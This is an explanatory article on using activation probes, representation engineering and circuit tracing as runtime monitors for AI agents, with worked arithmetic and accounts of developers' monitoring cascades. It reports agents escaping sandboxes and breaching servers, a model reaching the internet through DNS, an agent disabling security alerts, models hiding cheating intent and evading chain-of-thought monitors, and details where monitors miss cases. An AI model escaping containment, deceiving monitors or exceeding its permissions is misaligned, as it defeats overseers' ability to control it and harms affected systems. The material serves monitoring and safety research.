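# Interpretability techniques as runtime safety layers for AI agents: representation engineering, circuit tracing and refusal probes

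## Activations, probes and the three techniques

Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Researchers first used most of its methods to study finished models, by running a model on chosen examples and trying to explain the result. Some researchers now propose running these methods while a model is in use, so that its internal computation can trigger an alarm or a correction. A component that does this is a runtime safety layer.

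The proposals matter most for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps. A coding agent asked to find out why a program crashes might read a log, open a file, edit it and run a test. Each result goes back into the model's input before it produces the next step. The whole sequence of messages, tool calls and results is called the trajectory. People can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may have deleted a file before anyone notices the mistake, so a warning is most useful before the agent acts. According to *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), agents increasingly rely on monitors of this kind to catch unsafe intent, policy violations and prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the agent reads in order to redirect it.

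Representation engineering, refusal probes and circuit tracing all start from a model's activations, the internal values it computes as it runs, which don't appear in an agent's transcript. The obvious way to watch an agent is a text monitor, a second language model that judges the agent from its visible transcript.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes how the activation develops. It starts as a fixed list of numbers for the token, and each layer adds two contributions to it. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other comes from a small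 network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the activation into probabilities for the next token.

In a real model the list has thousands of entries. Three are enough to show the arithmetic.

A single entry seldom has a clear meaning, so researchers look for a direction, which is a fixed vector in activation space along which some property, such as harmfulness, increases. The simplest way to find one is to subtract averages. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at the same layer and token position, and average each set. If the harmful average is (4, 1, 3) and the harmless average is (0, 1, 0), the difference is (4, 0, 3). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit direction w = (0.8, 0, 0.6). The second entry is zero because its average was the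 same in both sets. Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts for each of 13 open chat models. They repeated the subtraction at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the candidate that did best when they tested its effect on the model's behaviour.

Now a new prompt arrives with activation x = (2, 1, 1). Its score is the dot product of w and x:

0.8 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2

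On this scale, the average harmless prompt scores 0 and the average harmful prompt scores 5, so x is slightly closer to the harmless average. Computing the score doesn't change the model.

The same vector can also serve to change the model's computation. Removing the direction means subtracting from x the part of it that lies along w:

x − 2.2w = (2 − 1.76, 1 − 0, 1 − 1.32) = (0.24, 1, −0.32)

The new activation scores 0 on w, and its second entry is unchanged. Adding the full difference instead gives x + (4, 0, 3) = (6, 1, 4), which scores 7.2. In both cases, the later layers use the altered activation, so the model's output may change. Steering means adding, removing or limiting a direction while the model runs.

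The first operation reads activations and the second changes them, so they need different evidence. A direction may track a property that the model does not use. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) therefore separate correlation experiments, which test whether a score predicts the property, from manipulation experiments, which test whether altering the activation alters the behaviour. They warn that a direction good enough for reading may work poorly for control. A monitor can rely on correlation alone as long as the correlation holds in use, but steering needs evidence that changing the activation changes the behaviour.

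### Linear probes

Subtracting averages ignores how widely the examples scatter around them. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property, and it can learn its weights from the individual examples. The idea goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which studied image classifiers. They attached a separate linear classifier to each layer and trained it to predict the image's class from that layer's activations, without letting the training change the model. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points at once.

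In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the deepest layer Alain and Bengio list. Processing can only keep or lose information about the image, but deeper layers put it into a form that a simple classifier can use. They illustrate this with a lion, shown once as a picture and once as the raw data of an image file. The data holds more information, but only the picture helps a person get away in time. A safety probe can therefore detect a property with very little computation if the model has already put it into a usable form, but a low score may only mean that the information is present in a form the probe cannot use.

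A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, and the probe is usually trained with logistic regression. The probe turns the score into a probability p = σ(w·x + b) that the example is harmful, where b is a constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each example labeled harmful adds −ln p to the total loss and each one labeled harmless adds −ln(1 − p), so confident mistakes add the most. Training adjusts w and b until the total stops falling. The resulting w generally differs from the difference of averages, but suppose training ends with the same w as before and b = −2.5. Then w·x + b = 2.2 − 2.5 = −0.3, and p is about 0.43. This x would add about 0.85 to the loss if it came from a harmful prompt and 0.55 if it came from a harmless one.

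Every token has its own activation, so a prompt of a thousand tokens yields a thousand scores, and the probe's designer has to choose how to combine them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, which takes activations from a layer near the middle of the model and averages the scores over all tokens. It also reports tests of more complex probes that contain small neural networks.

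Probes are appealing because they use activations the model must compute anyway to reply, so the only extra computation is a small sum. However, a probe doesn't give a reason for its output. Its weights are spread across the whole activation, which *GateWatch* (2026) identifies as the obstacle to explaining or debugging a linear probe's decisions.

### What each technique produces

Representation engineering, named by Zou and colleagues, finds directions for high-level concepts in a model's activations and uses them to read or change its behaviour. Zou and colleagues collect activations from paired prompts that differ mainly in the concept of interest, then usually take the line along which the differences vary most rather than averaging them. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), keeps their division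 into reading and control. Reading produces a score and can run on every token. For honesty, Zou and colleagues plotted a score for each token and layer while a model told the truth or lied. Control changes the activations and, through them, the text. With a fixed direction, it can also run on every token. A variant that computes a new direction for each input is stronger but needs extra runs of the model, which removes much of the method's advantage in compute.

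A refusal probe predicts whether the model will decline a request. *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of models that refuse too readily, trains a logistic regression probe at each layer on the activation at the last input position, just before the model predicts the first token of its answer, and keeps the layer that best separates compliance from refusal. The probe outputs one number per request. It could score every token, but it was trained on only one position, so its scores elsewhere would need separate testing. In an agent, it would naturally run once before each message or tool call. A refusal probe also predicts something different from a harm probe. Models decline for many reasons, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions across 11 kinds of refusal, including those where the request is unclear or beyond the model's abilities. An accurate refusal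 probe will also give a low score to a harmful request that the model is about to carry out.

Circuit tracing works with features, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes as interpretable building blocks that the model uses in its computation. A trained dictionary decomposes each activation into these features. The dictionary is a second network that learns a very large number of directions, under the constraint that only a few may be active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, the number of features ranged from 300,000 to 30 million, with around a hundred active on a given token. A feature is active only when its score passes a cut-off. If w in the example were a feature with a cut-off of 1, the activation x would switch it on at strength 2.2; with a cut-off of 3, it would stay at zero. The trainer of a probe picks a property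 in advance, but researchers work out what a feature stands for after training, by looking at the texts that activate it, and they can get it wrong.

Circuit tracing then estimates how features influence one another and the output on a given prompt, and draws the result as an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues build each graph for one output token. Circuit tracing is the only one of the three techniques that offers an account of how the model arrived at its output, but it is much too slow to run on every token. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that tracing a simple question about an image takes 20 minutes on one H100, a data-centre processor. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, use a faster method that traces the model's own neurons and needs no dictionary. They traced 10,000 short arithmetic examples in about six hours on four such processors, or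 roughly 8.6 processor-seconds each. That may be quick enough to examine a step that another monitor has flagged. The length of agents' transcripts is another obstacle. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to judge whether generated code is correct, skips every prompt longer than 550 characters.

### From scores to alarms

Somebody must set a threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm may stop the agent, pass the case to a more compute-intensive monitor or alert a person. The detection rate is the share of bad cases the monitor flags at that threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), for instance, a probe flagged about 258 of the 343 steps at which an agent failed to call a tool it needed, a detection rate of about 75% on data resembling the probe's training data.

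Suppose a probe scores seven cases on the scale of the worked example. The three bad cases score 5.1, 3.4 and 2.2, the last being x, and the four harmless ones score 2.6, 1.0, 0.3 and −0.5. A threshold of 2 catches all three bad cases but also flags one of the four harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 3 with the same probe removes that false alarm but misses x, so the detection rate drops to two in three.

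Researchers often prefer a summary that does not depend on the threshold, and the usual choice is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a bad case and S⁻ that of a harmless one, and ties count half. The seven cases form 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The bad case wins in 11 of them, all but the pair of 2.2 and 2.6, so the AUROC is about 0.92. That sounds excellent, and yet an operator who can afford no false alarms at all would still miss a third of the bad cases.

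An agent monitor's false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to a token, a step or a whole trajectory. A chat filter may score each request only once, but a monitor that reads an agent before every action has many chances to wrongly flag the same harmless task. Gao calculates that if each reading has a 5% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, ten readings give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

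Researchers disagree about what these techniques can do for an agent in use, and the next five sections cover their positions in turn. Kramár and colleagues treat probes as a first screen that takes little compute and passes uncertain cases to a language model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also combines probes with monitors that need more compute. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) presents interpretability as a way to see reasoning that a model may misreport when it explains itself. Zou and colleagues want to change the representations behind unwanted behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues offer circuit tracing as a way to explain how a given output came about. Gao, the sceptic among them, grants that activations carry useful signals but denies that a good probe score is enough to show that an alarm works.

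## The case for probes as a cheap first screen

### The cost argument

A developer whose agents take millions of steps a day could have a second language model check every step, but that model would have to reread the agents' long contexts, which could use a good part of the compute that the work itself takes. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues argue in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that a probe avoids this rereading because it only uses activations the monitored model has already computed in order to reply. They want the probe to check everything so that the language model only has to read the cases that need it. They don't claim that a probe judges better than a good language model.

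McKenzie and colleagues report that a probe needs about a million times less computation than a language model monitoring the text. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. An activation in Llama-3.3-70B, the open model they probed, has 8,192 entries, so a linear probe needs 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions per token, or about 16,000 operations. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for every token it reads, so a monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, a million times as many as the probe.

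The argument works only for whoever runs the model. A company that uses a closed model through its developer's API receives text but no activations. It could run an open model over the same transcript and probe that model, but this would add the computation that probing was supposed to avoid.

The factor of a million also compares a probe with a text monitor, while the proposal is to use both. Suppose the probe costs p per exchange, the text monitor costs c, and the probe passes on a share f of the traffic. The average cost of checking an exchange is then

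p + f × c

With p at about a millionth of c, the total cost depends almost entirely on f. If the probe sends 5% of the traffic on for review, the whole system costs a twentieth as much as reviewing everything. This large saving comes from how well the probe sorts the traffic, and hardly at all from the probe's own low cost.

### A test on high-stakes exchanges

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect "high-stakes" exchanges, in which a model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences. These exchanges don't necessarily involve misconduct. For example, a request for medical advice is high-stakes even if the request is honest and the answer is good. In an agent, such a probe would flag the moments worth watching, and another monitor would check whether anything had gone wrong.

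OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples. When the researchers simply asked it for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied too much on a few telltale words, and a probe trained on them might have learned little else. So the researchers had it generate situations first, then write messages for each in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of every example from 1 to 10 and its confidence on the same scale. The researchers dropped examples with stakes between 4 and 7 or confidence below 8, and used a simple word-counting classifier to remove examples whose label was obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

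The tests used six datasets from other sources: two medical collections, a mental-health set, conversations with a general assistant, prompts that people wrote to provoke bad answers, and ToolACE, which contains examples of tool use. The test portions hold 6,461 examples, half of them high-stakes. Only 734 come from ToolACE, the set closest to an agent's work, so the results are mostly about conversation.

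The probes read layer 31 of the model's 80 and score each token separately, so McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining the scores. Suppose three tokens score 3, −1 and −1. The maximum is 3, the mean is about 0.33 and the last token gives −1, so the same exchange can look alarming or harmless depending on the rule. An attention probe learns a second vector that determines how much each token counts. If it gives the three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the combined score is 0.6 × 3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.4. The attention probe did best on the development data, slightly ahead of the plain mean and of a variant that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens. Probes that looked only at the last token consistently did badly. The researchers' explanation is that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

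The best probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91 across the test sets. McKenzie and colleagues compared them with language models of several sizes, some prompted and others fine-tuned on the same synthetic data as the probes. The probes beat the 1-billion-parameter models, the prompted and fine-tuned versions of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and a prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A fine-tuned version of that Llama model did better than the probes, as did prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters.

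The ranking changes at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where the prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama model overtook the probes. At that rate, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. The probes detect far more at false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%, which they consider acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second look. But by the formula above, a probe that passes on 20% to 40% of harmless traffic reduces the cost of review by a factor of 2.5 to 5 at most.

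Probes improve quickly when trained on examples from the traffic they will monitor. Adding as few as 32 of these examples to the synthetic data raised the probes' scores noticeably, and with more they outperformed even the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the fine-tuned language models the same examples, so this doesn't show that probes gain more from them. Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that some probes on GPT-4o beat prompting without such additional examples. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference to their own more carefully optimised prompts and the larger gap between their training and test data.

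Several features of the test inflate every monitor's scores. GPT-4o labeled both the training data and the test sets, so a probe may have scored well by reproducing GPT-4o's judgments of what is high-stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with the labels. The researchers also removed ambiguous cases from the test sets, which a developer cannot do with live traffic. Some of the remaining errors were crude. The attention probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Tone and wording could also lower the score of a high-stakes exchange.

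### Cascades and rare cases

A cascade is a monitor in which a first detector, here a probe, decides which cases go to a second one that uses more resources. A full cascade has two thresholds. If the probe's score is below the lower threshold, the system clears the exchange without further review. If the score is between the two, the system escalates the exchange to a language model or a person. If the score is above the upper threshold, the system flags the exchange at once and may stop the agent without waiting for that review.

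McKenzie and colleagues tested a simpler rule. They sent a chosen percentage of exchanges, those with probe scores closest to the median, to a language model and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, escalating 40% of the exchanges worked as well as running that model on all of them. In general, the cascade matched a stronger monitor with a half to a third of the compute. Adding even a small language model that did worse than the probe on its own improved the result, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. No cascade beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model run on every exchange.

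The median rule suits the paper's test data better than it would suit an agent's traffic. Half of the test cases are high-stakes, so the median falls near the border between the two groups, where the probe is least certain. If only one exchange in ten thousand is harmful, the rule would send reviewers the most typical harmless traffic. A cascade for rare events needs thresholds on the probe's score itself.

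Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, and a probe detects 95% of the harmful ones with a 5% false-alarm rate. We assume for now that the probe can only clear an exchange or escalate it.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Escalated | 95 | 49,995 | 50,090 |
| Cleared | 5 | 949,905 | 949,910 |

The probe sends about 50,000 exchanges to review and misses 5 harmful ones. Only one in 527 of the escalated exchanges is harmful, which would make the probe useless as an alarm. It is still valuable as a screen, because the reviewer reads only a twentieth of the traffic and finds harmful exchanges 19 times as often as in a random selection.

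A second-stage reviewer that catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would pass on about 86 harmful exchanges and 500 harmless ones. A person who reads all 586 would find that roughly one in seven is harmful. The whole system would catch about 86 of the original 100 harmful exchanges, fewer than either stage would catch alone, because each stage can miss cases and neither can recover the other's misses. Designers therefore set the first stage's threshold low to catch as much as possible and let later stages filter out the false alarms.

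The upper threshold is much harder to justify. If a probe like the one McKenzie and colleagues tested, with 43% detection at 1% false alarms, could stop an agent by itself, it would make 43 correct stops in this example and about 10,000 wrong ones. Reducing the wrong stops to ten would require a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. Their test sets contain only about 3,200 low-stakes examples, far too few to measure a rate that low. The evidence supports using a probe to clear and escalate, but gives little reason to let it stop an agent by itself.

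One way to find the 5 exchanges that the probe cleared by mistake is to review a random sample of everything it clears. A 5% sample adds about 47,500 reviews and nearly doubles the reviewers' work. Each missed exchange has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one of the five is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

The sample is more useful for estimating how much the probe misses, though even this takes many batches. If reviewers find nothing harmful in 47,500 cleared exchanges, the usual 95% upper bound on the rate is 3 divided by 47,500, or 60 missed cases among all the cleared exchanges. Reviewers therefore can't tell from a clean sample whether the probe misses 5 cases or 50. If it misses 5 per batch, they could expect to find about five misses after sampling twenty batches, which is enough for a rough estimate. A common failure would show up much sooner. If agents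 began misbehaving in a new way in 1,000 of the million exchanges and the probe missed every one, a single sample would contain about 50 of them.

Developers have to produce test cases deliberately for failures that are both rare and new. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take long observation to detect. It describes auditor agents that search for situations where a model misbehaves. OpenAI also checks whether its safeguards would detect the failures these agents provoke.

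### OpenAI's layered monitoring

Some developers already run probes in deployed products. Examples are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, a defence against jailbreaks, and Kramár and colleagues' probes for Gemini. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) points out that both systems address misuse by people, not misalignment. Misalignment here means that the model itself acts in ways its developer did not intend, such as deceiving a user or acting without authorisation.

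OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) gives the most detailed public example of a cascade against misalignment. The system has four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI has tuned to catch as many cases as possible, accepting false alarms, according to *OpenAI* (2026), an article in the Spanish-language technology publication Diario TI. A random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag still goes to the next layer, because OpenAI is still evaluating whether they detect unknown forms of misalignment. Random sampling works best for this purpose. It also addresses a limitation that McKenzie and colleagues concede, that a probe's designer has to choose in advance which concepts to look for and may miss an important one.

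At Layer 1, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. If it finds something suspicious, Layer 2 starts an investigating agent, which can read the original agent's earlier transcripts, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need intervention, such as an agent escaping its sandbox (the closed environment it is supposed to work in), while the alignment investigator collects behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

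Layer 3 applies only to sensitive workloads. An automated investigation compares the agent's transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs, system telemetry and records of past incidents, before deciding whether to alert a person. It is the only layer that doesn't depend on what the agent wrote or computed. If an agent omits a connection to an outside server from its transcript, the connection can still appear in the network log.

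The most urgent alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the workload automatically. But Diario TI reports that even after several stages of filtering, false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for every workload. It sends pages at night only for frontier training. It sends pages for other traffic during working hours, and has turned them off for internal use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

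OpenAI doesn't use the probes everywhere. According to NDTV Profit, internal Codex traffic and frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which the company trains its most advanced models by rewarding successful behaviour, skip Layer 0 and go straight to the model reviewer. NDTV Profit gives the reason as "the sensitivity of the probes", which is ambiguous. It may mean that the probes raise too many alarms on this traffic, in which case the exemption makes economic sense, since a screen that escalates most of its input saves almost nothing. It could also mean that the probes respond too strongly to differences between this traffic and their training data, or that OpenAI considers the probes themselves too sensitive to expose there.

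Whatever the reason, the exemption limits what we can learn from OpenAI's system about using probes as a first screen. Both exempt workloads are among those OpenAI treats as sensitive, and a language model reviews their traffic without a probe screening it first. The reviewer runs at the end of every turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its context, and OpenAI plans to add checks at least every 30 minutes. The probes screen other traffic, where a miss presumably does less harm. OpenAI has published no detection rates, and without those and the share of traffic that the probes escalate, outsiders cannot calculate how much review the probes save or how many problems they miss.

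OpenAI offers two incidents as evidence that its monitoring system works. The first is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, agents running an OpenAI research model escaped their isolated environment and then broke into the platform's servers. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors switched on for that evaluation. When it later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors running, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the real incident. The company believes the warning "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

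OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. The company also expanded the system after this incident, so the replay tests the monitors on a case whose outcome their designers already knew. The replay compares the new system with no monitoring at all, and a much simpler system might have raised the same alarm. Whether anyone would have acted in time depends partly on the day of the alert. OpenAI pages people about evaluations only during working hours, so a 30-hour margin covers a night but not a weekend, unless the alert is one of those that pause the work automatically.

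The replay also provides little evidence about the probes. They may well have screened this activity, since OpenAI's exemption does not cover evaluations, but the published accounts credit the monitoring system as a whole and don't identify which layer detected the escape first. The 5% sample alone could have been enough, because an attack that lasts for hours gives it many chances, though it is a poor way to catch a single bad exchange. If OpenAI samples step by step and the probes had missed all of 100 suspicious steps, there would still have been a more than 99% chance that the sample included at least one of them.

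The second incident happened live in September, when a model in a training run found a way to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. It used DNS, the system that translates web addresses. The monitors flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. This is better evidence than the replay because nobody knew in advance what the monitors would have to find. But it is probably evidence for the model reviewer and the layers after it. If frontier training already skipped the probes in September, as it did under the October description, the probes had no part in the detection.

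Both cases test the whole system, and OpenAI has changed that system quickly. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, found several vulnerabilities in the version in place up to 21 July. At the end of October, Diario TI reported that OpenAI said it had fixed most of them and was still working on one fix. Monitoring is only one of the company's defences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also lists alignment training, sandboxing and safeguards that block an action outright.

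The reviewer in the second stage matters as much as the probe in the first. OpenAI found that reviewers based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than reviewers based on two other models of the same generation, though it acknowledges that it had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol. This indirectly supports screening, because a developer with a fixed budget can afford a better reviewer if a probe has already cleared most of the traffic, and the gain from the better reviewer may outweigh what the probe misses.

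### What Anthropic and Google disclose

Anthropic and Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, monitor the agents that work inside their companies. Diario TI (2026) compares what the three developers had disclosed by 30 October and mentions activation probes only for OpenAI. All three use language models to monitor other language models and rely heavily on reading the agent's chain of thought.

Anthropic describes how it monitors internal use of its models in a risk report of August 2026, with data up to 15 July. An automated system reviews transcripts after the fact, using models weaker than the ones being monitored. The company says that most of its high-risk internal use takes place where monitors can see it, but it gives no percentages. For part of the traffic, it reviews only a random 0.2% of transcripts, so a bad transcript has a 1 in 500 chance of being reviewed. This part included the incidents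 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests.

The cost argument is most persuasive here. A probe could score all of the traffic that Anthropic now samples, and the scores could determine what reviewers read. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, if the budget allows about 10,000 reviews, reviewers who choose at random will see one harmful exchange on average. If they instead read what a probe flags, and the probe does as well on harmful exchanges as the best one of McKenzie and colleagues did on high-stakes ones, they will see 43. Such a probe would miss more than half of the harmful exchanges but still greatly improve on random sampling, as long as its detection rate holds on an agent's traffic. A small random sample would still help estimate what the probe misses.

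Google DeepMind published a plan in June 2026 that treats AI agents as possible insider threats, like disloyal employees. It proposes measuring monitoring by coverage, detection and response time. A prototype reviewed about a million completed tasks by coding agents, and the company used what it learned to build a live monitor for its agent Gemini Spark. A DeepMind vice-president told *Fortune* that parts of the plan are in production, but the company has not said which.

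DeepMind reports that most of the events its prototype flagged came from misunderstandings or excessive zeal rather than hostile intent. OpenAI gives a similar example in *How we measure alignment*, where an agent told by a user not to send Slack messages took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A probe trained to detect deception would probably give this agent a low score, because an agent that has misunderstood its instructions is not lying. A probe trained to detect high stakes has a better chance of flagging it, because disabling security alerts is consequential whatever the agent's reasons.

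Using a probe as a first screen to save compute assumes that the language model is the more accurate monitor. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether activations can also reveal dangers that text monitors cannot detect, and *Rogue AI agents* raises the same question for developers who already have strong text monitoring. One of METR's findings about Anthropic is a reason to take this question seriously. Diario TI reports that in an incident involving the model Mythos 5, a text monitor flagged about 50% of the agent's actions when it could not read the chain of thought and only about 1% when it could. The agent's justification seems to have misled the monitor. Even if a probe escalated all of those actions, a text monitor that read the chain of thought would still clear nearly all of them.

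## The case for reading activations when the text may mislead

A text monitor depends on what an agent writes. That text can mislead the monitor, as in the Mythos 5 incident, or leave out the reason for an action, so that sabotage looks like an honest mistake. Some researchers therefore want monitors to read activations too, hoping the activations still contain what the text omits.

In early 2025, models' written reasoning looked like a good place to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models often wrote in their chain of thought that they were going to cheat on a task, and that a second language model caught them by reading it. OpenAI also found that penalising such thoughts left most of the cheating in place and could make the model hide its intent, so it advised developers against putting strong training pressure on the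 chain of thought. Later that year, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research cut the rate at which the model o3 withheld or distorted relevant information from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) cautions that such results rely on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning.

### Chains of thought are becoming less informative

OpenAI has since measured how much a monitor can learn from GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tests in which a second model answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. OpenAI gave this monitor only Astra's chain of thought, only its actions and outputs, or both.

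Astra's chain of thought was less informative to the monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra tends to write shorter chains of thought, some of them almost empty, and they often lack the evidence a monitor needs. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, but not in every test. On one set of health questions, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. Astra can also complete more tasks without writing any reasoning, and it is much better than earlier models at following instructions about the form of its chain of thought. It sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI told it to.

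The trend seems to continue in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, OpenAI reports that it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of recognising evaluations.

Astra's architecture has added to the concern because its looped Transformers run the same layers several times, which lets the model do more computation before writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that humans could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI is confident that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

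These results weaken the case for reading the chain of thought more than the case for text monitors in general. Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. In a sabotage test, Astra almost never evaded a monitor that OpenAI had built for the test and given access to the whole trajectory. OpenAI also expects many highly destructive actions to be recognisable without the chain of thought.

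Cases are harder to judge when the same action could be innocent or deliberate. An agent that sabotages safety research by doing it badly may produce the same transcript as an agent that isn't good enough at it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the company needs auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought, and the company's system card lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

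### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) translate an activation into a description in ordinary English and, unlike probes, don't need a property chosen in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed them at Anthropic and describe them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation, inserted into a fixed prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a description of it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

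‖h − AR(z)‖²

that is, the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. Suppose the original is (0.8, 0, 0.6) and the reconstruction is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If this is also the average error, and the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 0.32, the descriptions preserve 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 75% of the variation. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 60% to 80%.

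The verbalizer learns to write descriptions through reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activations from those descriptions.

This objective doesn't require readable English. A private code would work just as well, and some early runs produced garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on another Claude model's summaries of text snippets, then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far in later training. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

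Readable descriptions can still be wrong. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that NLA claims about the text are about 64% accurate for general topics and 24% for specific quotes or numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that claims are more reliable when they recur at several neighbouring tokens, and they advise reading for themes. More seriously, they acknowledge that the verbalizer, as a full language model, might infer things that the activation doesn't encode. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this.

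Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLA descriptions match something the model uses. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that contained a formula rewarding even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions mentioned it. The researchers then edited the descriptions so that even numbers led to a penalty, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two resulting activations. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and steering in a random direction had less effect. This is good evidence that the description captured a cause of the behaviour, although the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt.

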